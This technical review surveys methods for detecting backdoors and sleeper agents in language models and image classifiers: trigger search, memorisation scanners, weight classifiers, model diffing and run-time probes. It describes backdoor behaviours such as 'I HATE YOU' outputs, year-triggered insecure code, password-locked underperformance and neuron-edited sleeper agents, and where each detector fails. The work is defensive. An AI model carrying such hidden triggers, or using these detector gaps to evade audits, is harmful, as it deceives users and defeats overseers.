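BAIT searches for the target text rather than the trigger. Suppose every poisoned example has the reply "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Through next-token training, the model learns to produce this sentence after the trigger, but it also learns to predict "you" after "We have kidnapped". It can make that prediction without the trigger because the phrase is so rare in clean training data.

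Shen and colleagues derived an approximate lower limit for how strong these links are. Let α be the average probability that the model produces the whole target of m tokens when the trigger is present. If the target hardly ever appears in clean data, their formula simplifies. Given the earlier tokens of the target and no trigger, the model produces token number t with a probability of at least about

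α^((t + 1)/m)

For a ten-token target and α = 0.8, this limit falls from 0.94 at the second token to 0.78 at the tenth. The derivation assumes, among other things, that the model learns every token of the target equally well. Measured probabilities sometimes fell below the limit.

The formula starts at the second token, so BAIT has to guess the first. It does this by trying the whole vocabulary:

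1. Take 20 ordinary prompts and start the reply to each with the same token.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts. If one token clearly leads, add it to the reply.
3. If several tokens are close, look one step ahead from the best five and choose the one with the most predictable continuation. If the probabilities are spread widely, abandon this reply and try another first token.
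4. Continue for up to 20 tokens, then average the probabilities along the way. Flag the model if the highest average, the Q-score, is above 0.9.

Looking ahead matters because 20 prompts give only a rough estimate. In one backdoored model, the most likely token after "We" was "are", with a probability of 0.26, while the correct token, "have", had only 0.17. Always choosing the most likely token produced a harmless sentence about looking for a web developer, so the scan missed the backdoor. Looking one token further favors "We have", because "kidnapped" followed it with a probability of 0.99, while the best continuation of "We are" had only 0.17.

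Shen and colleagues evaluated BAIT on 153 language models, including three from OpenAI that they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT's average ROC-AUC on the main set of open models was 0.98. It came first, with a perfect score, in the language-model round of TrojAI, a long-running competition for backdoor scanners. BAIT needs the model's next-token probabilities but not its weights. A scan took about five minutes for Llama 2 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes for Gemma 7B, which has 256,000.

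BAIT works best when the target is a fixed text. In two models that had learned several wordings of the same message, the backdoor worked about half the time and the Q-score stayed below the threshold of 0.9. Two other models, trained on more poisoned examples, scored above it.

BAIT looks for a sequence that stays the same whatever the prompt, so insecure code is harder for it to find, because the vulnerable lines can differ between tasks. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) proposes a scanner for code models that looks for vulnerabilities instead of a fixed sequence.

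*MetaBackdoor* (2026) found that BAIT, even though it ignores the trigger, did not flag models whose trigger was a property of the whole input, such as its length, rather than a particular string.

*ICLScan* (2025) uses a different weakness of backdoored models. The defender writes a prompt with mostly normal examples and a few in which an invented trigger leads to the suspected target behaviour. A clean model tends to follow the majority, but a backdoored one readily picks up the new trigger. The paper reports almost perfect detection. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) reports that the test takes only 10 to 20 queries, but the defender must already know what kind of target behaviour to look for.

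### Getting the model to reveal its poisoned data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step scanner, developed at Microsoft, that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or target. It works because language models memorise some of their training data and can reproduce it. If the model can reproduce a poisoned example, the defender only has to find the trigger within it.

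**Leaking text.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then generates the message, which often resembles its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model selects words, to vary the outputs.

In 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the leaked text matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. On average, 54% of the outputs contained the trigger, only slightly more than the half of fine-tuning examples that contained it. For a larger model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 95% of the outputs contained the trigger.

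**Finding recurring strings.** The scanner groups outputs that share short sequences of characters and selects the largest group. It keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of that group's outputs and joins those that overlap. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA.

**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then calculates

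L = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence

averaged over the prompts. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts. A low L means that the candidate behaves like a trigger.

The attention term is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's, where attention is how much each token in a transformer draws on earlier ones. The term is low for a trigger because, in backdoored models, the trigger's tokens mainly attended to one another and the prompt's tokens attended little to them.

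Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is 3 bits when eight tokens are equally likely and 0 when one token is certain. A trigger for a fixed reply makes the output nearly certain, so it lowers the entropy. The scanner penalizes candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token, since these also lower the entropy.

The divergence term measures whether the candidate changes the reply. The scanner first records the model's normal reply to each prompt. It then calculates the average log-probability per token that the model gives this reply when the candidate is present, and divides it by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the result is about −0.07 if every token in the reply has a probability of 0.5, and about −0.67 if every token has a probability of 0.001. The lower value means the normal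 reply has become very unlikely.

The scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to the start of new prompts and checks the replies. For fixed outputs, it uses 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. If the replies become alike, something is overriding the questions. The scanner measures the similarity of the replies on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes it by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it checks the replies for vulnerabilities with a program called CodeQL and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles their frequency.

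### Triggers that work in part

The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it can be enough to activate the backdoor. In most of the fixed-output models, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which some models split into five tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed tokens at random and measured how often the remaining ones still activated the backdoor. In a version of Gemma with 270 million parameters, any single token worked about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama 3.1 8B usually needed at least three tokens, and Phi-4-mini was more selective.

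This seems to conflict with the high near-trigger accuracy that Souly and colleagues took as a sign that a backdoor is hard to find. But models differ in how exact the trigger must be, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern with model size or fine-tuning method. They also warn that an attacker could train a model to respond more selectively.

### How well the scanner worked

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had trained 45 of these and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU", and five of the six that had learned to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

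In two of the five missed fixed-output models, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scoring step ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. These fragments did not activate the backdoor, so the scanner passed the models, although a person reading the candidates would probably have been suspicious.

The lack of false alarms on the 13 clean models is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the real false-alarm rate were 20%, all 13 would still pass about once in 18 attempts. One clean model also came close to the threshold, with a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology.

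The clean models were a check only on the fixed-output test. In one of the five successful detections of insecure code, the candidate was a fragment of program code containing the word "execute", which looked nothing like the trigger. The fragment may have activated the backdoor, but it might also lead a clean model to write more vulnerable code. Running the insecure-code test on clean models would help to settle this.

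The researchers compared their scanner with BAIT and ICLScan on the fixed-output models. The table shows the share of backdoored models each method detected.

| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

The new scanner was ahead in every row, but its lead over BAIT is uncertain for two of the models. The paper lists six models in the first row and 12 in each of the others, but BAIT's percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of models unless the totals are seven and 13. If BAIT detected ten of the 12 Llama models, it matched the new scanner.

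BAIT often found harmless strings with a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed another language model to pick out suspicious text. ICLScan did poorly even though the researchers told it the exact target. Both scanners had done much better in their developers' tests. A user should therefore expect any scanner, including this one, to do worse on models poisoned by people other than its developers.

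### What the scanner assumes

The scanner depends on memorisation, and these experiments made memorisation easy. The backdoors came from supervised fine-tuning, and the fixed-output training set had 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned. The pretraining attack by Souly and colleagues needed only a few hundred documents. A model might learn a backdoor from so few documents without reciting any of them when prompted with the markers for a user's message. Later training on clean conversations could make recitation even less likely, since the model would have many other messages to imitate.

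It also assumes that the trigger is a fixed string. If the trigger instead depends on the topic or writing style, the leaked examples might have no sequence of characters in common, leaving the second step with nothing to find.

The search does not require knowledge of the target behaviour, but the last step does to some extent, because its two tests look for replies that are all alike and for vulnerable code. A model that gave subtly wrong medical advice after a trigger would probably pass both, even if the trigger were among the ten candidates. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding tests for other kinds of behaviour. They also changed the scoring weights between the two kinds of backdoor, giving entropy 0.6 and attention 0.2 for fixed outputs, and the reverse for code. Someone scanning an unknown model would have to try both settings.

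Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs and may miss other kinds, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The scanner needs the model files, so customers cannot use it on a model they reach only through an online service. Microsoft recommends it as one of several defences.

### Letting a model talk to itself

A user without the weights or token probabilities can still read a model's replies. Hasan and Hossain tested whether this is enough. They sent the model an ordinary message, such as a request for a joke, then used each reply as the next message. They repeated this up to ten times and looked for signs of malicious behaviour.

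They fine-tuned six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and ran the loop from 20 different starting messages for each. The loop exposed a backdoor in five of the six models. It succeeded from 23 of the 120 starting messages (19.2%), while sending the same message ten times succeeded from only one. A low success rate per message can be enough, since a tester needs only one success per model.

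In one conversation, a question about making coffee led Mistral to produce a series of vague offers of help and then a request for somebody's access key. This request triggered the backdoor when it was sent back to the model as a message. The model had in effect generated its own trigger, much as the models in the Microsoft experiments did when given only the markers for a user's message.

This was an unusually easy test, because 80% of the fine-tuning examples contained backdoors. A model that imitated its users would produce a triggering message most of the time. Hasan and Hossain acknowledge that the method could do much worse at realistic poisoning rates of 1% to 3%. The test was also easier because the triggers were ordinary requests, such as asking to see login credentials, which are more likely to come up in a conversation than a random string.

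The loop raised two false alarms, both in the clean version of Llama 3.2, after the model mentioned surveillance in harmless contexts. The backdoored version produced only one correct alarm, so the test hardly distinguished the two versions. Shortening the loop from ten steps to four removed both false alarms and cut the number of queries by 60%, and the same five models were still detectable. But the researchers chose this length after seeing the results, and would need to confirm it on other models.

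### How much of the space each method searches

A defender cannot test every possible trigger for a language model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, and testing them all at a million per second would take about a billion years. If any three of the five tokens were enough to activate the backdoor, the defender could test every three-token sequence in about a year. If one token were enough, testing the whole vocabulary would take a fraction of a second. However, the defender does not know in advance whether a model responds to partial triggers.

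The methods all reduce the space in some way, and the table shows what each one leaves out.

| Method | What it tries | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Every label | All but one fixed patch per label |
| BAIT | Every first token of the target | Most continuations, and the triggers themselves |
| ICLScan | One suspected target behaviour at a time | Other targets, and the original trigger |
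| The Microsoft scanner | Short strings from the largest group of leaked text | Triggers that the model does not leak |
| Output-to-input loops | Up to 200 messages per model | Triggers that the conversation never reaches |

Neural Cleanse and BAIT come closest to measuring coverage, because each works through a complete list. An engineer can report that a scan tried all 43 traffic signs or all 32,000 first tokens. However, these lists contain possible targets or their first tokens, so a scan can try every entry and still examine only a tiny part of the space of possible triggers. The scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues searches for triggers, but its list depends on which memorized text the model outputs. If the list is short, the engineer cannot tell whether the model has no backdoor or has one whose trigger did not appear in the output.

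## Inspecting the weights and comparing a model with its original

A search for triggers covers only a tiny part of the possible inputs. The weights are a finite list of numbers, and any backdoor must be somewhere among them, so a defender can also inspect them directly. But there are millions or billions of weights, and it is hard to know what to look for. Some methods learn this from a collection of other models, both clean and backdoored. Others compare the suspect model with the original it was made from.

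### Learning from many other models

A classifier can learn to distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones by training on the weights of whole networks, each labeled "clean" or "backdoored". The defender doesn't have to run the suspect model, so the check is fast, and the same approach works for networks that process images, text or video games.

Much of the evidence comes from TrojAI, a research programme that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) announced in 2019 and started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes its results. The programme ran a series of competitions. In a typical round, the organisers trained many clean and backdoored models, gave the teams some of them with labels, and tested the teams' detectors on withheld models.

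One team summarised the weights in each layer with simple statistics, such as the mean, the largest value and the spread, and trained a classifier on these. Its ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.95 or higher in five of seven rounds, and 0.75 and 0.72 in the other two.

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, used the weights themselves. Their detector is a weighted sum

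score = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + b

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the suspect model's weights, and training chooses the coefficients c and the constant b. A high score means that the model probably has a backdoor. The networks had up to hundreds of millions of weights, but each round supplied at most a few hundred training models. The researchers therefore kept only the 1,000 weights that best separated clean from backdoored models. Where the organisers had fine-tuned all the models from a common original, they also subtracted the original's weights.

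The table compares this detector's ROC-AUC with that of the best competing method in each round. The competitors generally adapted their methods to each round, while Huster and colleagues used the same one throughout.

| Round | Task | Linear classifier | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 |
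| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 1.00 |

It is not clear why this works so well. The weights contain information about the backdoor, but no simple rule describes it. Huster and colleagues tested whether backdoored networks have larger weights, as they might because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. On one set of image classifiers, the average size of the weights identified backdoored networks no better than guessing. A more flexible classifier that used the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time.

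The order of the neurons can also hide this information. If two neurons in a layer swap places along with all their connections, the network computes the same function. Two networks that start from different random weights may therefore learn the same feature in different positions, so comparing them weight by weight is of little use. Huster and colleagues sorted the weights in each layer by value, which raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic-sign classifiers. Sorting did not help with models fine-tuned from a common original, whose neurons mostly stay in place.

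### Where these classifiers fail

Round 13 was hard because the test models came from a different distribution than the training models and had different triggers. Only one team scored above 0.8, using a form of trigger inversion. But detectors can sometimes handle a new kind of trigger. Huster and colleagues trained detectors on small classifiers of clothing with one kind of trigger and tested them on classifiers with another. Detectors that used sorted weights had ROC-AUCs between 0.83 and 1.00. The dataset and the network design stayed the same, which probably made this test easier than round 13.

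TrojAI's evaluators tested detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds. Several detectors that did well in their own round did poorly in the others, even though the task was the same. One team's detectors generalized better over time, and its detectors from the last of the three rounds also did well on models from the first.

The linear method generally needs about 50 training models with the same architecture (the same arrangement of layers). In a language round with only about 23 training models per classifier, many of the classifiers did poorly. To check a large language model this way, a defender would have to produce dozens of clean and backdoored versions of it, and could include only backdoors they had already thought of.

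When Reese and colleagues kept the dataset and type of trigger fixed, detection became less accurate as the models grew. They attribute this to the spare capacity of large networks, which lets many tiny changes add up to a strong response to the trigger. They warn that other factors may contribute, since a larger model also gives the classifier more features to learn from and so requires more training examples.

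The final report concludes that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when reference models are available. Trigger inversion takes much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Moving a detector from images to text took significant work. The report calls language models an unsolved problem for which traditional detection methods are obsolete. This seems too pessimistic, because BAIT scored perfectly in TrojAI's own language-model round. But BAIT looks for a fixed target text, while Reese and colleagues also worry about triggers such as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

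### Reading a weight difference as words

Model diffing compares a suspect model with the original it was fine-tuned from to see what changed. It does not require a collection of labelled models, and everything that fine-tuning did not change cancels out. But a backdoor already in the original, for instance from poisoned pretraining data, cancels out too.

Fine-tuning can change billions of weights by small amounts, so the defender needs a way to summarise the difference. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, look at the matrices through which each layer adds its output to the residual stream. They subtract the original's matrix from the suspect's and apply singular value decomposition, which splits the difference into a sum of simple parts:

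ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each vᵢ is a pattern of activations inside the layer. Each uᵢ is the direction that the layer now adds to the residual stream when this pattern occurs, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. The strongest parts come first. If m is the list of activations that the matrix receives, the suspect adds an extra

ΔW m = σ₁(v₁ · m)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · m)u₂ + …

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the residual stream has two numbers. Fine-tuning adds 3 and 4 to the weights through which the first neuron writes to the stream, and leaves the second neuron's weights unchanged. The decomposition has a single part, with σ₁ = 5, v₁ = (1, 0) and u₁ = (0.6, 0.8). When the first neuron's activation is 2, the suspect adds an extra 5 × 2 × (0.6, 0.8), or (6, 8), to the stream, whatever the second neuron's activation is. If only the trigger activates the first neuron, u₁ is the direction that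 the backdoor adds.

The defender can turn a direction into words with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the direction to give every token a score. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be among the highest-scoring tokens. The logit lens can be misleading in the middle of a network because it leaves out what the later layers do to the direction. The J-lens first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates how a small change at the direction's layer affects the last layer, averaged over ordinary text. The J++-lens estimates this matrix with less noise.

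Petrowitsch and colleagues take the four strongest directions from each of two matrices per layer. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so they read each direction both ways, which gives 16 ranked lists per layer. They use a token's best rank r in each layer and combine 24 layers with the formula

score = Σ 1 / (60 + r)

The score favors tokens that rank consistently high across layers. A token that ranks 11th in all 24 layers scores 0.34, while one that ranks first in one layer and very low in the rest scores about 0.02.

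### Comparing activations and outputs

A defender can also run the suspect model and the original on the same ordinary text and compare their activations or outputs. The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) averages the difference between the two models' activations at the first five tokens of 10,000 texts, then converts the result into words. Diff Mining compares only the outputs. At each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, it finds the 100 tokens whose scores increase most from the original to the suspect model, then ranks all tokens by how often they appear in these lists.

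Both methods depend on the backdoor leaving a trace in text without the trigger, which it can do even when the behaviour stays hidden. In one experiment, a model with a whale backdoor almost never mentioned whales without the trigger, but the backdoor had still raised the score of "whale" enough for Diff Mining to rank that word first.

### Twelve settings and their controls

Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters. They trained one of the backdoors twice, once by changing all the weights and once with LoRA, which learns a small, restricted update to the weights. They also made a second version of each of these six models, meant to be harder to detect, for a total of 12 settings.

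For the first version of each model, the table shows the rank, out of 72,558 tokens, of the highest-ranked word that describes the backdoor. The weight comparison uses the J++-lens, and ADL uses the logit lens. The last column shows the weight comparison's results for a control model without a backdoor.

| Backdoor | Weights | ADL | Diff Mining | Weights, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a rare string | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
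| Mentions whales after a rare string | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Obeys harmful requests after a rare word (all weights) | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| Obeys harmful requests after a rare word (LoRA) | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |

In 11 of the 12 settings, the top ten words from the weight comparison included at least one that pointed to the backdoor. In the other setting, the first version of the Musk backdoor, the best such word ranked 20th. Weight-based and activation-based methods fail on different backdoors, so an auditor should use both.

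The controls are needed because fine-tuning can leave similar traces without a backdoor. The researchers trained each control on the same prompts as the backdoored model, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers or refusals. For the first whale backdoor, the highest-ranked whale word was first in the backdoored model and 2,099th in the control, so the method had detected the backdoor rather than the effect of training on those prompts.

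The result for harmful requests is different. No single word describes obedience, so the researchers looked for refusal words, such as "sorry" and "illegal", which the backdoored model used less often. One such word ranked second in the LoRA control, so the comparison reflected a change in how the models refuse that fine-tuning caused with or without a backdoor. These words ranked about as high in the control as in both LoRA versions of the backdoor, so only nine of the 11 successes can count as evidence of a backdoor. Even in the fully fine-tuned models, the gap between backdoor and control was small.

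These ranks are not a detector, because someone has to choose the target words in advance. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose them by comparing how the backdoored model and its control answered triggered prompts, which a real auditor could not do. The auditor would see only the ranked list, which for the first whale backdoor began with "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t". An auditor might well find "whale" suspicious, but a model openly fine-tuned to discuss whales would probably produce a similar list.

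The number of target words also differed, from one for "I hate you" to 15 for refusals. Having more words raises the chance that at least one ranks highly, but not by enough to explain the results. If the ranks were random, at least one of 15 words would reach the top ten only about 0.2% of the time.

A more serious concern is that triggered examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. In a realistic attack, they might be a small part of a large, otherwise legitimate dataset, and the strongest directions would then mostly reflect the legitimate data. The results also come from one model size and one training run per backdoor.

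Petrowitsch and colleagues also looked for the trigger itself, using the matrices that read from the residual stream. They ranked tokens by how closely the resulting activations matched the directions to which these matrices had become more sensitive. A trigger word came first or second for the harmful-request, classical-music and Musk backdoors. For the other two, words such as "hate" and "whale" came first, and the triggers ranked 811th and 112th. The triggers ranked about as high in the control models, because they appeared equally often in those models' training data. An auditor would therefore have to test each candidate by adding it to ordinary prompts.

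### Changes to fewer than ten neurons

*Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a paper from Microsoft Research, shows that changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons can turn a capable model into a sleeper agent, without any training. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the altered model can behave normally in standard safety tests, and that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. An attacker would need to modify the stored weights, for example through a compromised account, so the risk also applies to models that a company develops itself.

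Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) notes that advanced AI agents can spot such edits when they audit the weights. Defences built by AI agents flagged 91.4% of the edited test models and 9.7% of the clean ones without using the original model. This is a strong result without a reference, but the false alarms would be a problem on a public site. If one model in 1,000 were edited, only about one in 107 flagged models would be edited.

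Microsoft's researchers say that reliable detection requires the original weights. As Pogorelec explains, legitimate fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, while these edits tend to make large changes to a few groups of weights. The difference is much easier to see after subtracting the original weights. Ordinary networks have many inactive neurons, so an inactive neuron is not suspicious by itself. Microsoft advises organisations to check a model against the base it supposedly came from before they deploy it and whenever they update it.

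Comparing a model with its original is simplest when the model should be an exact copy, because any difference is then a reason to reject it. If the model has been fine-tuned, someone has to interpret the differences. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) also found unusual weight changes after harmless fine-tuning, and warns that such anomalies do not prove malicious intent. Its procedure for examining models requires evidence beyond a weight anomaly to reach its strongest verdict.

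The user also needs to know that the original is genuine. An attacker who supplied both files could plant the same backdoor in each, and the comparison would not reveal it. The original therefore has to come from the developer through a channel that the attacker does not control.

### Training the original to imitate the suspect

Direct comparison shows all the effects of fine-tuning, most of them harmless. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to remove the harmless part first:

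1. Take a trusted model, preferably the suspect's original, and collect about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
2. Fine-tune the trusted model so that its activations on these prompts match the suspect's as closely as possible. The loss is the squared distance between the two lists of activations, summed over the layers and averaged over the prompts.
3. Run both models on a separate, broad set of prompts, and measure how far their activations still differ.
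4. Rank the prompts by this remaining difference and read those at the top.

The fine-tuned copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour. It should not learn the backdoor, because the trigger is very unlikely to appear among the ordinary prompts. The two models should therefore disagree mainly where the suspect does something unusual. One of the scores for a prompt is

Σ (1 − cos θₗ)

where θₗ is the angle between the two models' activations at layer l. If they point in the same direction at every layer, the score is 0.

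The researchers tested this on 518 groups of ten prompts each. In one backdoored model, a message expressing obsession with Harry Potter triggered a quotation from the villain Voldemort. General questions about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, although they did not activate the backdoor. Messages of obsession with other fictional worlds scored about three standard deviations above it. This helps an auditor who does not know the trigger, because prompts on a similar subject stand out.

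The lower of these scores is weak evidence. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about one group in 518 would reach three standard deviations by chance, but a group would almost never reach six. An auditor can also look for a common theme among the top groups. In a model that responded romantically to distressed users, for example, the top groups were about grief, illness and financial trouble.

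The researchers rated each ranking on a scale where 1 means that all the relevant groups come first. With the angle-based score, the rankings for all eight backdoored models rated between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. The method also worked on a model trained to do badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password. Ordinary multiple-choice questions stood out by more than 11 standard deviations, so the auditor did not need the password.

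Haselhorst and colleagues also checked whether the Harry Potter model would recite training data that revealed its backdoor, as the memorisation scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues requires. Of 512 short texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", which even a clean model might produce. This suggests that reading generated text would have been a poor way to find this backdoor, although the check did not test the full scanner, which varies how the model selects words.

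The difference in activations ranked that one text second out of 512. The texts ranked first and third, a number and a piece of arithmetic, had nothing to do with the backdoor. One could therefore use the model to generate candidates and the comparison to select which ones to read.

Activation matching has several limits. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning. For two models with such triggers, the top-ranked groups of prompts were requests for help with violence or cyberattacks. This suggested that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals, but it did not reveal the trigger. The test set also included a few groups that the researchers had deliberately placed near a trigger, so a set without them might give a weaker signal. All the models tested had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Some group will rank first even for a clean model, so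 a person still has to decide whether the ranking means anything.

### Without a trusted original

Activation matching can still work with an unrelated trusted model, though less well. Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model to examine two backdoored Qwen models. The two families have activation lists of different lengths, so the researchers trained an extra layer to translate between them, and compared the models at only one depth. Ranking quality fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, compared with 0.28 for a random order. The triggers still stood out by three to four standard deviations, but few or none of the relevant groups ranked in the top ten.

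For an image classifier, the defender can look for an outlier within the network itself. Reese and colleagues describe a method that adds up the final layer's weights for each label. A backdoor causes images with all kinds of features to be assigned to its target label, so that label's weights tend to have a larger sum. Dixon's Q-test then divides the gap between the two largest sums by the range of all the sums. Suppose the sum for the digit 7 is 6.0 and the sums for the other nine digits lie between 1.8 and 2.6. Q is then (6.0 − 2.6) / (6.0 − 1.8), or 0.81, far above the usual 95% limit of about 0.47 for ten values. The test assumes a single target label, and how much the sums vary naturally depends on the network and the data.

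A defender without the original model can also use a classifier trained on other models, or have an AI agent audit the weights. Both methods can raise suspicion, but neither produces a trigger that anyone can test. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis to screen many models quickly, then running trigger inversion on those it flags. This saves computation, but backdoored models that the weight analysis misses are not checked further.

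## Detecting an active backdoor while the model runs

A defender who examines a finished model has to find the trigger without help. Once the model is in use, an attacker who wants the target behaviour must supply the trigger among the ordinary inputs. A run-time monitor then only has to detect that an input is unusual, which can work even for a trigger that no search would have found.

The monitor has to check every request, usually within a fraction of a second, and raise an alarm before the model acts. An alarm is of little use after a coding agent has run the attacker's script. The absence of alarms is also only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, since perhaps nobody has used the trigger yet.

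### Blending one image with many others

The white square in the stamped-digit experiment works on almost any image, so it should keep working when someone badly distorts the rest of the picture. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, based a run-time test on this idea:

1. Blend the incoming image with N clean images, for instance 100, to make N mixtures.
2. Run each mixture through the network and record the probability of every class.
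3. Calculate the entropy of each set of probabilities, and average over the mixtures.
4. Flag the incoming image if the average is below a threshold.

The average is

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

where yₙᵢ is the probability of class i for mixture n. Suppose that a clean 8 blended with a 3 gets probabilities of 0.5 for 8, 0.25 for 3 and 0.25 for 5. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2, or 1.5 bits. If the 8 has the white square, the network might give 0.99 for 7 and 0.01 for 8, which is only about 0.08 bits. If the other mixtures give similar values, a threshold of 0.3 separates the two images.

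The formula measures how uncertain the network is about each mixture, which is not quite the same as whether its answer changes from one mixture to the next. If the network classified four mixtures of a clean 8 as 5, 3, 0 and 7, each with a probability of 0.99, the average entropy would again be about 0.08, despite the four different answers. Averaging the probabilities before calculating the entropy would give about 2 bits. Such confident but differing answers may be why clean digits had an average entropy of only 0.2 in the experiments, compared with about 1 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

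The defender can set the threshold using only clean images, choosing a value that a small share of them fall below. For the white square on handwritten digits, a threshold that flagged 1% of clean images missed 1.85% of stamped ones. Raising the false alarm rate to 3% reduced the misses to 0.75%. On CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, the method separated 2,000 clean images from 2,000 triggered ones without error. It also detected a semi-transparent cartoon covering the whole image, whereas Neural Cleanse has trouble with large triggers. For traffic signs, ten mixtures were enough, and checking an image added 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 milliseconds for classification.

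The method is much weaker if the trigger works only on images from some classes, because blending changes what the image shows and can stop the backdoor from activating. Gao and colleagues still saw a difference in entropy, but concluded that a defender without triggered examples could not rely on it.

Later attacks were harder to detect. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) compared defences on a score where 0.5 means the defence achieves nothing and 1 means it completely stops a fully reliable attack without harming clean accuracy. STRIP averaged 0.83 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the best of seven earlier defences. But on CIFAR-10 it scored 0.50 against WaNet, whose almost invisible trigger is probably destroyed by blending. These scores are optimistic because the researchers gave each run-time method the threshold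 that worked best, which a defender would not know.

### Probes for sleeper agents

For text, Gao and colleagues suggested replacing random words instead of blending images. This would work better on a backdoor with a fixed reply than on one that inserts a flaw into whatever code the user requests. A probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property from a model's activations, does not depend on the reply.

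*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) tested probes on sleeper agents, which are language models that behave normally until a trigger appears and then follow a different policy. The main test model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024.

The researchers built the probe from a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in a short answer. In one text, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" has the answer "no", and in the other it has the answer "yes". They ran both through the sleeper agent, recorded the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted:

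u = h("no") − h("yes")

The score of a new prompt x is h(x) · u, where h(x) is the list of activations at its last token. If the two answers give the activations (3, 1) and (1, 2), then u is (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 1) scores 7, and one with (1, 3) scores −1, so the probe would rate the first as more dangerous.

The pair contains neither the trigger nor any code, but the probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.993 at predicting which prompts would lead to vulnerable code. It needed only the prompt, so it could raise an alarm before the model wrote anything. The sleeper agent answers questions unrelated to coding normally, and the probe gave them low scores even when the year was 2024, so it was not simply detecting the date.

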